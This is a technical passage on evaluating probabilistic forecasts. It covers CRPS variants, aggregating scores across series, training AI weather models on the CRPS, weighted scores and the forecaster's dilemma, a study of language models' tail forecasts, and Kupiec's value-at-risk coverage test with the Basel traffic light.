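| 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 | 284 MW | 308 MW | 8% |

Scores from different grids are therefore not comparable. The honest forecaster appears worse on the nine deciles than the overconfident one does on the ten levels in the last row. No fixed factor converts scores between grids, because the error also depends on the forecast. The error is 9% for the honest forecast and 8% for the overconfident one.

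The ten levels in the last row do well because each lies in the middle of an equal slice of probability. Zamo and Naveau recommend such levels, (i − ½)/m, which Jochen Bröcker had shown in 2012 to give the lowest expected plug-in score. With a few tens of these levels, the plug-in score was more accurate than other combinations of levels and estimator were with several hundred. The fair version is wrong here because quantiles are not random draws. There is no sampling bias to remove, so the correction makes the score too low.

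Some forecasting methods can't produce every level that the evaluator requests. Zamo and Naveau requested 1,002 quantiles of wind speed from one such method, quantile regression forests, and got only about a hundred distinct values on average. Interpolating between the distinct values restored much of the accuracy in their simulations. When a method provides fewer than about 30 levels, they advise caution even with averages over many forecasts.

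Quantiles for successive days should also not be joined as if they were ensemble members. A 2025 guide for hydrologists from ECMWF shows why with an artificial ten-day river forecast of 11 members. The members agree on the total volume but disagree on the day of the peak. Joining the lowest value from each day into one path, the second-lowest into another, and so on leaves each day's CRPS unchanged. But the new paths range from very dry to very wet, and the CRPS for total flow rises from 127 to 438 m³/s.

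### Averaging over series of different sizes

Evaluators usually divide each series' mean score by the typical size of the series or, as in a skill score, by the score of a simple baseline forecast, so that the largest series don't dominate the average. The choice of divisor can change which forecasting method ranks first.

Suppose two forecasters are tested on a large grid with a mean demand of 8,000 MW and a small one with a mean demand of 50 MW. A baseline forecast has a mean CRPS of 200 MW on the large grid and 20 MW on the small one. Forecaster A scores 80 MW on the large grid and 20 MW on the small one, and forecaster B scores 140 MW and 12 MW.

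| Method | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 50 MW | 76 MW | A |
| Divide by mean demand, then average | 0.205 | 0.129 | B |
| Divide by baseline score, then average | 0.70 | 0.65 | B |
| Divide by baseline score, then take the geometric mean | 0.63 | 0.65 | A |

The small grid has almost no effect on the plain average. Dividing by mean demand leaves the large grid with almost no effect, because demand there is easy to predict relative to its size. Dividing by the baseline score lets both grids affect the result, but the ordinary average of the ratios depends on the baseline. If the baseline had scored 40 MW on the small grid instead of 20, A would have won with an average of 0.45 against 0.50. The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, avoids this because the baseline's scores cancel when two forecasters are compared, so replacing the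 baseline never changes their order. However, it rewards large proportional gains on a few series, and A wins under it without improving on the baseline on the small grid.

These choices matter for benchmarks of pretrained time-series models, which learn from large collections of series and then forecast new ones without further training. *$t_0$* (2026) introduces one such model and describes GIFT-Eval as the field's standard benchmark. GIFT-Eval has 97 forecasting tasks from 23 datasets in seven domains, with data recorded at intervals from seconds to years. *$t_0$* sorts its results by the CRPS aggregated over these tasks.

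The 97 results are not independent, since there are about four tasks per dataset. The mix of tasks also determines how much each kind of data counts, and yearly and quarterly data have only one task each. *GIFT-Eval* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports each model's rank as well as its CRPS. Another check, used in *$t_0$*, is the win rate, the share of tasks on which one model has a lower CRPS than another. Ranks and win rates don't depend on the units of the series, but they count a tiny improvement as much as a large one.

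### The CRPS as a training loss

Developers of AI weather models also use the CRPS to train them. Early models learned by minimizing squared error, for which the best single forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm might arrive in either of two places, the average is a weak storm spread over both, so the forecasts became smoother at longer horizons. A model trained on the CRPS instead generates a small ensemble at each training step by adding random noise inside the network. The training algorithm computes the ensemble's CRPS against the observed weather and adjusts the network to lower it.

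The ensembles used in training are small because each extra member requires more computation, and the plug-in score is seriously biased for small ensembles. In Ferro's normal example, training with two members on the plug-in score would push the model towards about 0.38 of the correct spread. Alet and colleagues trained FGN with two members and the fair score.

The fair score can fail to penalize members that are far from the outcome. With two members, it is zero whenever the outcome lies between them, however far apart they are. In larger ensembles, if all members but one match the outcome exactly, the last can take any value without changing the score. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, point out that such cases become more likely in the low-precision arithmetic used to speed up training. For ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS model, they therefore used an "almost fair" score, which is 95%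 fair CRPS and 5% plug-in CRPS. This mixture penalizes the stray member but favors slightly overconfident forecasts. With two members, Ferro's calculation shows that the spread with the best expected score is 0.95 times the true spread.

Lang and colleagues compared 50-member forecasts from AIFS-CRPS with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from February to September 2024. The AI model's scores were 5–20% better for most upper-air variables. For total rainfall, the higher-resolution version was better for roughly the first eight days and worse towards the end of the 15-day forecast. It could also be worse at very high altitudes. The researchers attribute this to the weights in the training loss, which combines many variables and altitudes into one number and gave less weight to levels with lower air pressure. The choice of weights, already a problem in the leaderboards, here also affects what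 the model learns.

Alet and colleagues, who developed FGN, compared its forecasts of 2023 weather with those of GenCast, an earlier AI ensemble from Google DeepMind. FGN had a lower CRPS for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and forecast horizon. The average improvement was 6.5% and the largest was 18%. FGN's training loss scored each location separately, which doesn't guarantee realistic patterns across locations, so they also scored averages over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across. FGN was 8.7% better than GenCast on these.

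The almost fair score has since spread to short-range rain forecasting. *IRENE* (Camilletti, Franch and colleagues, 2026) used it with ten members to train a model that forecasts rain over Italy up to two hours ahead from radar images. The loss was computed on a logarithmic scale of rain intensity, because errors in heavy rain would otherwise count much more than errors in light rain. An imperfect model trained on this scale will make different compromises from one trained on the original scale. Measured in millimetres per hour, IRENE's CRPS was lower at every horizon than those of DGMR, an earlier AI model, and STEPS, a method that extrapolates the movement of the rain. Its forecasts still lost fine detail as the horizon grew. Adding a second network, trained to tell forecasts from real radar images, fixed this but left too much fine detail at long horizons.

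## Where a better CRPS does not mean a better forecast

The forecaster with the lower CRPS can be the wrong choice for a particular user, even when an evaluator computes the score exactly and averages it over many occasions. This can happen to a grid operator who has to prepare for rare emergencies, because errors about rare events barely change the score.

### Rare disasters

Suppose that on 99% of days demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 8,000 MW and a standard deviation of 500 MW. On the other 1%, an emergency moves the mean to 12,000 MW. One forecaster reports both possibilities with their true probabilities every day, while a second leaves out the emergency. Their expected CRPS values are 316.11 and 316.45 MW, a difference of 0.1%. On an ordinary day, doubling the forecast's standard deviation raises the expected CRPS by 46 MW, over a hundred times as much.

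Leaving out the emergency raises the CRPS only slightly because the threshold form squares the error in probability. If a forecast misstates the probability of exceeding x by ε across a range of L megawatts, the expected score rises by ε²L. Here ε is 0.01 and L is about 3,400 MW, so the increase is only 0.34 MW. The same omission worsens the logarithmic score by 0.26, nearly as much as doubling the ordinary spread does (0.32).

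The CRPS can barely change even when a forecast's extreme quantiles are badly wrong. In *Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks*, Maia, Castro-Camilo and Browell (2026) forecast daily fault counts in British network districts by adding a separate model of extreme counts to an ordinary quantile regression. In one of their simulations, the true 0.9999 quantile averaged 30 faults. The typical error at that level was 60 faults for the regression alone and 4 for the combined model. Yet placing every quantile above the 0.999 level 60 faults too high would raise the CRPS on an ordinary day by only 0.00006 faults. Because the two models also gave identical forecasts below a certain quantile, the researchers compared them with a weighted version of the CRPS.

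### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on the occasions that turned out to be extreme rewards forecasters who always predict disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Forecaster's Dilemma*.

Suppose an evaluator multiplies a proper score S(F, y) by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. If the outcomes have density g, the expected loss is

∫ w(y) g(y) S(F, y) dy.

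Suppose a proper score S is multiplied by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, and the forecaster believes y has density g. The expected weighted score is then proportional to the expected value of S when y has density proportional to w(y)g(y). Because S is proper, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting that density instead of g. If the weight is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the best report is the distribution of outcomes given that they exceed the threshold. With a threshold of 8,822 MW, a forecaster who believes demand has a 5% chance of exceeding it gets the best expected score by reporting a 100% chance.

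Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes to show the effect. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part, μ, with variance 1/3, and noise with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knew μ and issued the correct distribution. The unconditional forecaster always issued the long-run distribution. The "extremist" knew μ but added 2.5 to every forecast. In the table, 1.64 is the 95th percentile of the outcomes, and the last column uses the weighted score explained below.

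| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, only outcomes above 1.64 | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist has by far the worst CRPS overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. The logarithmic score shows the same reversal. The reversal disappears when μ explains most of the variation, because the perfect forecaster then anticipates the extremes too. Scoring only the extreme outcomes is therefore most misleading for events that are hard to predict, such as recessions and earthquakes. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official over the lack of warning before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were later acquitted.

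The same thing happened with real forecasts of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, a model with changing coefficients and volatility had a CRPS of 0.143 for the current quarter, against 0.167 for a model that held them constant. When Lerch and colleagues kept only the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, the order reversed, with the changing model scoring 0.236 and the constant model 0.214. The selection also made the constant model's forecasts for the current quarter look worse than its forecasts for four quarters ahead, which scored 0.157.

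Evaluators can safely select occasions by the forecast, or by information the forecaster already had. Maia and colleagues, for example, checked calibration on the windiest 20% of days. Wind speed was an input to their model, so they were not choosing days by the number of faults.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

The threshold-weighted CRPS emphasizes extremes without creating the dilemma. It puts a weight inside the integral:

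∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

The weight now depends on the threshold x and not on the outcome y. At each threshold, the forecaster still minimizes the expected Brier score by reporting the true probability, and multiplying by a fixed, non-negative weight doesn't change that. The evaluation also includes every occasion, so a forecaster who always predicts extremes is penalized for false alarms on days without them.

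To concentrate on high values, an evaluator can set the weight w(x) to 1 above a threshold r and to 0 below it. For an ensemble, this amounts to raising every member and outcome below r to r, then computing the ordinary CRPS. This version is proper but not strictly proper, because it ignores differences between forecasts below r. A weight that rises smoothly from near 0 to 1 around r keeps some sensitivity below r.

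The evaluator must choose the weight without using the outcome or any competitor's forecast. A weight that depends on the outcome brings back the forecaster's dilemma, and one that depends on the forecast lets forecasters choose which of their errors count. The threshold may vary between occasions, for example by season, if the evaluator sets it in advance and uses it for everyone.

The "Tail-CRPS" in *DeepLévy* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) breaks this rule because it covers only values below the forecast's own 10th percentile and above its own 90th. Forecasters can therefore lower the score by widening their distributions, which moves both percentiles away from most outcomes. For the ordinary demand forecast, the honest report has an expected Tail-CRPS of 45 MW. Doubling the spread lowers this to 6.5 MW, although it makes the ordinary CRPS worse. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that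 widening can lower the score and mention fixed thresholds as a stricter alternative. They kept the measure because it applies equally to all models, but wider forecasts can still score better.

The researchers' own model, designed for heavy tails, had a Tail-CRPS of 0.461, against 0.479 for the closest competing method. That competitor had the better ordinary CRPS, at 0.266 against 0.293. The coverage results are better evidence for the new model. Outcomes exceeded its 0.995 quantile 2.4% of the time and the competitor's 3.5%, when the correct rate is 0.5%. But each forecast consisted of only 100 simulated paths, too few to estimate such a quantile precisely. For the two real datasets, Bitcoin returns and Covid-19 cases, the researchers also tested only on periods they had selected because the outcomes were heavy-tailed, which favors a model designed for heavy tails.

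In the study of network faults, the threshold also came from a forecast. It was the quantile at which the model of extremes took over, between 0.75 and 0.90 depending on the district. This is less of a problem because both models shared that quantile, so neither could gain an advantage by moving it.

Even a proper weight can't make up for a lack of extreme outcomes. If no outcome in the test period exceeds r, the score on every occasion is

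∫ (1 − F(x))² dx, taken over x above r.

This expression depends only on the forecast, and it is lowest for the forecaster who gives extremes the least probability. In the emergency example with r at 10,000 MW, the honest forecaster scores 0.17 MW on an ordinary day, and the one who ignores emergencies scores almost exactly zero. If the days are independent, there is a 37% chance that 100 of them pass without an emergency, in which case the second forecaster has the better score.

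In simulations with 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution, Lerch and colleagues found that raising the weighted score's threshold made significance tests on that score increasingly favor a forecast whose tail was too light.

The honest forecaster has the better expected weighted score, but only narrowly, at 19.83 MW against 20.00 MW. Weighting widens the gap from 0.1% to 0.9% because it removes the loss from ordinary demand levels, which otherwise dominates both scores. The gap is still small because the formula squares the error in probability.

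### Volatile periods

Volatile periods dominate an average of CRPS over time, just as large grids dominate an average over grids. Dividing by a baseline's score doesn't correct this when calm and volatile periods belong to the same series.

Suppose demand has a standard deviation of 100 MW on half the days and 1,000 MW on the other half. Forecaster A gets the spread right on volatile days but triples it on calm ones, while forecaster B gets it right on calm days but halves it on volatile ones. The CRPS ranks A first, even though B's proportional error is smaller, because the same proportional error adds ten times as much to the score on volatile days.

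David Bolin and Jonas Wallin proposed a scaled CRPS that removes this effect. Written as a loss, it is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are again independent draws from the forecast.

| Forecaster | Expected CRPS | Excess CRPS | Excess scaled CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 310.3 MW | – | – |
| A: spread tripled on calm days | 323.6 MW | 13.3 MW | 0.147 |
| B: spread halved on volatile days | 333.2 MW | 22.9 MW | 0.117 |

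Dividing by the forecast's own spread would reward forecasters for widening their distributions, but the logarithm exactly removes this incentive. To see why, let b be E|X − X′| for the forecast and c the same quantity for the true distribution. Because the CRPS is proper, the expected distance between a draw and the outcome is at least (b + c)/2. The expected scaled score is therefore at least ½ + c/(2b) + ½ log b. This bound is lowest when b equals c, and forecasting the true distribution attains that minimum.

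The scaled score also has drawbacks. It isn't in megawatts, and it is undefined for a point forecast, which has no spread to divide by. It penalizes overconfidence more heavily than the CRPS does, because a further megawatt of error can add 1/b to the loss, and 1/b grows without limit as the forecast narrows. A user may also want volatile days to count for more. If an operator pays for reserve power by the megawatt, errors on those days do cost more.

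### Several quantities at once

An average CRPS over several places or hours doesn't depend on how the forecast values vary together. In *A Dataset of One-Dimensional Idealized Probabilistic Fields*, Skok and Pic (2026) constructed 50-member ensembles for 101 points along a line, with the same distribution at each point but different dependence between points. Some ensembles had smooth members and others had jagged ones. Where the distribution had two peaks, the ensembles also differed in how their members switched between them. Apart from sampling noise, the average CRPS is the same for all the ensembles.

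The energy score extends the distance form of the CRPS to several quantities by replacing absolute differences with straight-line distances between vectors:

E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

The energy score, the multivariate version of the CRPS, is strictly proper, so an error in the dependence between variables raises the expected score, but often only slightly. Ziel and Berk simulated two normally distributed quantities with a correlation of −0.8. A forecast with the right distribution for each quantity but a correlation of 0.3 had an energy score only 5% worse than that of the correct forecast.

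For two grids that each have a standard deviation of 500 MW, that error raises the forecast standard deviation of total demand to 806 MW, when the true value is 316 MW, so the operator would hold far too much reserve. Ziel and Berk argue that the percentage change in the score is a poor guide, because a small difference can still be large compared with its noise. Using the Diebold-Mariano test, they found that the energy score detected errors in dependence about as well as other scores. An operator who needs only the total can also apply the CRPS to it directly, and the faulty forecast then scores 32% worse than the correct one.

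### When proper scores disagree

Under any proper score, a forecast that mixes the true distribution with a wrong one never has a worse expected score than the wrong one alone. Lerch and colleagues credit this result to Robert Nau. But proper scores can rank other imperfect forecasts differently, as the CRPS and the logarithmic score did with the halved and doubled spreads.

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found a reversal of this kind among language models. They tested 29 models from seven providers, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from standard benchmarks.

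Their main test used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations grow, fight and sometimes collapse. The researchers ran games between AI players, froze each one at a certain turn and gave the language models a written report on the state of the world. The models forecast six quantities, such as a civilization's treasury and population, at seven horizons, giving five quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 for each forecast. The researchers joined the quantiles with straight lines to compute the CRPS. The models also answered matching yes-or-no questions, such as whether the treasury would exceed its earlier level.

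The table shows rank correlations between capability and accuracy. A positive number means that more capable models forecast better.

| Forecasts | Score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Game, shortest horizon | CRPS | +0.67 |
| Game, longest horizon | CRPS | −0.42 |
| Game, yes-or-no questions | Brier | +0.45 |
| Four game quantities prone to decline, all horizons | CRPS | −0.51 |
| The same four, from the same quantiles | Brier | +0.50 |
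| Measles cases, 2 weeks ahead | CRPS | +0.64 |
| Measles cases, 16 weeks ahead | CRPS | −0.42 |

The fourth and fifth rows are the clearest evidence of disagreement between scores. The fifth row uses Brier scores for the probability of exceeding the median outcome, read off the quantiles the models had already given, so the format of the questions can't explain the reversal. The size of the correlations is less certain because they come from 28 models, many of them closely related. The 95% interval for the longest game horizon runs from −0.72 to −0.02.

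Merrill and colleagues attribute the reversal to accelerating growth followed by a drop. To isolate this pattern, they simulated 50 epidemics in which cases rose exponentially until an intervention cut transmission. They gave the models 60 days of unlabeled numbers and had them forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation was −0.62. The reversal did not appear in series that grew linearly before a similar drop, though they report the correlation for these series as +0.61 in the main text and describe it as null in an appendix. Real influenza data, with milder rises, also showed no reversal.

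On this explanation, more capable models detect the growth and extrapolate it further. Their 0.9 quantiles rise with the trend while their 0.1 quantiles hardly move, so the upper quantiles are far too high when growth stops. For the four game quantities prone to decline, the correlation for the pinball loss at the 0.9 level fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest.

Identifying that growth could stop did not always improve the forecasts. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, it identified currency reform as a possible end to the hyperinflation but still extrapolated the trend. Its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. Telling the models what the data represented made the correlation positive for Covid-19 but did not change it for hyperinflation.

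The researchers also compared four versions of Llama 3.1. On the simulated epidemics, greater model size made the CRPS worse at the longest horizon, and so did post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They scored sampled forecasts in this experiment, so the five-quantile format doesn't explain the effect either.

Some of the real-world evidence is weaker. The correlations were −0.54 for Covid-19, −0.67 for US house prices and −0.59 for hyperinflation, but the researchers chose those episodes because a trend had broken. They accept that selecting by outcome prevents them from estimating how often such failures happen in practice. The measles data are more convincing because they cover every usable season from 1928 to 1962, a total of 1,339 series.

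More capable models did not forecast measles worse in every respect. At 16 weeks, only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 0.9 quantiles, when 90% should have, but more capable models tended to come closer to 90%. Most forecasts were therefore too low, so the losses behind the reversal probably came from a minority of forecasts that were far too high.

Merrill and colleagues also computed Brier scores at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of measles outcomes, and more capable models did better at all nine. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over every threshold, so the worse CRPS of these models probably comes from thresholds above the 90th percentile, where few outcomes occur.

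The expression ε²L shows how this can happen. A small error in probability adds little to the score when L is a few thousand megawatts, but L can be arbitrarily large when a forecaster extrapolates exponential growth. If a forecast wrongly gives a 10% chance that cases will exceed each level between 10,000 and 1,000,000, the error adds 0.1² × 990,000 = 9,900 cases to the score. On the measles data, some models had a mean CRPS above 100,000 cases, while three mid-ranking models from Mistral averaged about 400.

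The reversal shows that a benchmark with only yes-or-no questions can miss serious errors in the upper tail. It doesn't show that more capable models are worse forecasters in general, since they did better at short horizons under the CRPS too. When forecasting measles cases 16 weeks ahead, a hospital that needs the probability of cases exceeding a fixed capacity would tend to do better with a more capable model, as long as that capacity is within the usual range of outcomes. A hospital that rents beds in proportion to the forecast's 0.9 quantile would tend to do worse with the more capable model.

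## Kupiec's test of interval coverage, step by step

The CRPS hardly changes when an extreme quantile is wrong, yet banks use one such quantile to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses. In April 1995 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, proposed letting banks calculate this capital with their own models. A bank that understated its risk could hold less capital, so supervisors needed a way to check the models against actual losses.

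Value-at-risk (VaR) is a quantile of losses. A bank that reports a one-day 1% VaR of $10 million expects to lose more than $10 million on 1% of days, so the VaR is the 0.99 quantile of its daily losses. In *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, Kupiec (1995) proposed a test that compares the number of days on which losses exceeded the VaR with the number expected.

The test works for any prediction interval, because a VaR forecast is itself a one-sided interval. With a two-sided interval, an outcome beyond either end is a miss. An evaluator can also test each end of a 90% interval separately, against an expected miss rate of 5%, to see whether nearly all the misses fall on one side.

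### Building the test

The evaluator first turns the forecasts and outcomes into a series of ones and zeros, with a one for each miss. Let p be the stated probability of a miss, n the number of forecasts and x the number of misses. If the misses are independent and each has probability p, the probability of the whole series is

p^x (1 − p)^(n − x),

with a factor of p for each miss and 1 − p for each of the other forecasts. This is the likelihood of p. The evaluator can calculate the likelihood of any other miss probability in the same way, and it is highest for the observed share of misses, x/n. Kupiec's statistic compares the likelihood of the stated probability with this maximum:

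LR = −2 ln[(1 − p)^(n−x) p^x / ((1 − x/n)^(n−x) (x/n)^x)]

If the observed share equals p, the ratio is 1 and LR is 0. LR grows as the share moves away from p in either direction. An equivalent form is easier to calculate:

LR = 2[x ln(x/(np)) + (n − x) ln((n − x)/(n(1 − p)))]

Evaluators usually use an approximation to decide whether LR is too large. If the stated probability is correct and n is large, LR is close to z², where z = (x − np)/√(np(1 − p)) is the number of standard deviations between the actual and expected counts. Since z is then roughly standard normal, z² roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A variable with that distribution has a 5% chance of exceeding 3.84 (1.96²), so the test rejects the forecasts at the 5% level if LR is above 3.84.

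For 100 two-sided 90% intervals, the test accepts 16 misses (LR = 3.45) but rejects 17 (LR = 4.60). It also rejects four or fewer. It rejects correct forecasts 4.4% of the time, close to the intended 5%, so the approximation works well here.

The test makes three assumptions: misses are independent, they all have the same probability, and the forecaster fixed each forecast before the outcome was known. The last assumption fails if the evaluator tests a model on the same days used to fit it. The fitting pulls the share of misses towards p, so the model can pass and still miss too often on new days. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996) describes independence as the primary assumption. Clustered misses, which are common in financial markets, violate independence.

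The outcome also has to be the quantity being forecast. A VaR model usually estimates the loss on a bank's end-of-day positions, assuming they stay the same until the next day. The bank's actual result also includes fees and the effects of trading during the day. The Basel Committee notes that fee income can hide a miss, while a loss on trades during the day can cause a miss that doesn't reflect an error in the model. It therefore asked banks to be able to test their models against both the actual result and a hypothetical one with unchanged positions. The capital rules used a ten-day VaR, but the Committee used one-day forecasts for the test because positions change too much over ten days.

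### A year of 1% forecasts

A year has about 250 trading days, so a correct 1% VaR should have 2.5 misses on average. If the bank has seven, the first term of the easier formula is 7 × ln(7/2.5) = 7.207, and the second is 243 × ln(243/247.5) = −4.459. LR is twice their sum, or 5.50, so the model fails the test.

The table gives LR for each count. The last column shows how often a correct model would produce that count, based on binomial probabilities from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

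| Misses in 250 days | LR | Result at 3.84 | Probability if the model is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.03 | Fail | 8.1% |
| 1 | 1.18 | Pass | 20.5% |
| 2 | 0.11 | Pass | 25.7% |
| 3 | 0.09 | Pass | 21.5% |
| 4 | 0.77 | Pass | 13.4% |
| 5 | 1.96 | Pass | 6.7% |
| 6 | 3.56 | Pass | 2.7% |
| 7 or more | 5.50 or more | Fail | 1.4% |

The test rejects a correct model when there are no misses or at least seven, which happens 8.1% + 1.4% = 9.5% of the time. Its actual size is therefore almost twice the nominal 5%, and most of the false alarms come from years with no misses.

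The chi-squared approximation treats LR as continuous, but the number of misses is a whole number, and with an expected count of 2.5 only a few values are likely. LR can be 3.56, 5.03 or 5.50, but nothing in between. The count also can't fall below zero, which is only 2.5 less than its expected value, and a count of zero is quite common.

Zero misses can also cause a software error, because the formula then includes the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. A program can avoid the error by setting the first term to zero, since x ln x approaches zero as x does. This gives LR = −2n ln(1 − p), or 5.03. A program that doesn't do this may return an error for about one correct model in twelve. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) describes the statistic as undefined in this case because of the logarithm.

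### Exact and simulated critical values

The evaluator can avoid the approximation by calculating an exact p-value from the binomial distribution. This is the total probability, under a correct model, of all counts with an LR at least as large as the observed one. For zero misses it is 9.5%, since seven or more misses have a higher LR. For seven misses it is 1.4%. The exact test at the 5% level therefore rejects only models with at least seven misses, and its size is 1.4%. The next count to reject would be zero, which has a probability of 8.1% and would raise the size to 9.5%, so no critical value brings the size closer to 5% without exceeding it.

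Simulation leads to the same rule. The evaluator generates thousands of series of 250 days with a 1% chance of a miss each day, calculates LR for each series and takes the 95th percentile as the critical value. This is 5.03, the LR for zero misses, so only a higher LR leads to rejection.

Lopez (1999), in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, simulated 10,000 series of 500 days. The simulated critical value for a 1% VaR was 4.81 instead of the usual 3.84, which rejected 7.5% of correct models (the exact rate is 7.1%). An LR of 4.81 corresponds to exactly one miss in 500 days. The test's size is 5.3% if one miss leads to rejection and 2.0% if it doesn't, so an evaluator who uses a simulated critical value has to state whether to reject the model when LR equals that value.

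A supervisor who worries only about understated risk can use a one-sided test, which ignores low counts. If a 1% model is correct, the probability of six or more misses is 4.1%, so the test rejects the model at the 5% level when there are six or more. Campbell also suggests using z instead of LR, because z is defined even when there are no misses. With 250 days and the usual cut-off of 1.96, z also rejects the model only at six or more misses, since it is 2.22 for six misses and −1.59 for none.

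### How often the test detects a bad model

If the true miss rate is 2%, twice the stated rate, the chi-squared version of the test rejects the model only 24% of the time. The table compares the three rules for 250 days. The last column covers a model that is too cautious, with a true miss rate of 0.5%.

| Test | Rejects at | Correct model rejected | True rate 2% | True rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
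| LR above 3.84 | 0, or 7 or more | 9.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| Exact LR test | 7 or more | 1.4% | 23.6% | Under 0.1% |
| Exact one-sided test | 6 or more | 4.1% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

The exact LR test greatly reduces false alarms with almost no loss of power against understated risk. But it can no longer detect an overcautious model, because even a bank with no misses passes. The one-sided test has more power against understated risk because it rejects at fewer misses, but it still passes most models with a 2% miss rate.

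Kupiec concluded that supervisors could not reliably verify a bank's loss estimates with standard statistical methods without very large samples. Campbell reports Kupiec's figures for a bank whose true miss rate is 3% instead of 1%. The test detects this about 65% of the time with one year of data and about 90% with two. (Campbell gives the one-year threshold as eight misses, but 65% is the probability of seven or more. The probability of eight or more is about 50%.) An earlier version of Lopez's paper cites Kupiec's results for smaller errors. When the actual and stated rates differed by about a tenth, the test generally detected the difference no more than 10% of the time, even with 250 to 500 days of data.

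An error of this size in the miss rate can mean a large error in capital. If losses are normally distributed, the 1% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and the 3% VaR is 1.88, so a bank that reports the 3% VaR as its 1% VaR understates it by about 20%. Campbell puts the understatement at 27% for a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails.

More data improves the test, but slowly. With 1,000 days, or about four years, the chi-squared test has a size of 5.5% and detects a true miss rate of 2% about 78% of the time. A bank's portfolio and model may change several times in four years, so the early misses may be weak evidence about the current model.

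The main problem is that misses are rare. If a forecaster issues 250 two-sided 90% intervals and the true miss rate is 20% instead of 10%, the test detects the error more than 99% of the time. The miss rate is again twice the stated one, but a correct forecast would produce 25 misses on average instead of 2.5. For the same reason, an evaluator can learn more about a forecaster's 90% intervals in a few months than about the 99% intervals in a year, although good coverage at 90% doesn't guarantee good coverage at 99%.

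Lopez ran 1,000 simulations of the test, each with 500 daily forecasts, and adjusted the critical values to give a size of about 5%. When returns were normal and the bank's model used a variance 25% too low, which raises the true miss rate to 2.2%, the test rejected the model 54.6% of the time. When the variance was 25% too high, the test rejected the model 32.3% of the time. The test did much worse when the model had the right variance but the wrong shape. The model assumed normal returns, but the simulated returns followed a t distribution with six degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. The true miss rate was about 1.5%, and the test rejected the model in only 13.0% of simulations.

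Campbell's simulations covered one year of returns with changing volatility. In one set, the bank knew each day's volatility but understated its VaR by a fixed percentage. The table compares Kupiec's test with Pearson's Q test, which counts outcomes in four bands of the forecast distribution: the worst 1%, the next 4%, the next 5% and the remaining 90%.

| VaR understated by | Kupiec's test rejects | Pearson's Q test rejects |
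|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 19.4% | 35.9% |
| 15% | 43.8% | 63.8% |
| 20% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

Pearson's test detects more errors because it also uses moderate losses, which are more common. But if a bank designed its model only for extreme losses, the test can reject the model for errors in a part of the distribution that doesn't matter for capital.

### What a pass is worth

Failing to reject a model is weak evidence that its coverage is correct, because many incorrect models also pass. Suppose a supervisor thinks a model is equally likely to have a miss rate of 1% or 2%. Over 250 days, a model with a 1% rate passes the chi-squared test 90.5% of the time, and one with a 2% rate passes 75.8% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the rate is 1% rises from 50% to only 54%.

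A confidence interval for the miss rate shows which rates are consistent with the data. The exact 95% interval contains every rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of misses or more, and at least a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or fewer. With four misses in 250 days, the interval runs from 0.4% to 4.0%. The model passes Kupiec's test easily, with an LR of 0.77, but the data are also consistent with a miss rate four times the stated one. With no misses, the interval runs from 0 to 1.5%, which includes the stated 1%, and the model also passes the exact test. With seven misses, the interval runs from 1.1% to 5.7%.

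The confidence interval for the miss rate is also useful when the test rejects forecasts on a very large sample, because the p-value alone doesn't distinguish a small error measured precisely from a large one measured imprecisely. If 1,100 of 100,000 independent 99% intervals miss, LR is 9.78 and the test rejects the forecasts. The confidence interval is 1.04% to 1.17%, so the stated 1% is almost certainly wrong, but the error may be too small to matter to a user.

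### The Basel traffic light

The Basel Committee's 1996 rules also count misses of the 1% VaR over 250 days, but they sort models into three zones instead of passing or failing them. The zones are green for up to four misses, yellow (now called amber) for five to nine, and red for ten or more. The yellow zone starts at the smallest number of misses for which a correct model has at least a 95% chance of that many or fewer. The red zone starts where that chance reaches 99.99%.

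The Committee used three zones because no single threshold both accepts most correct models and rejects most incorrect ones. The probabilities below follow from the Committee's binomial tables.

| True miss rate | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

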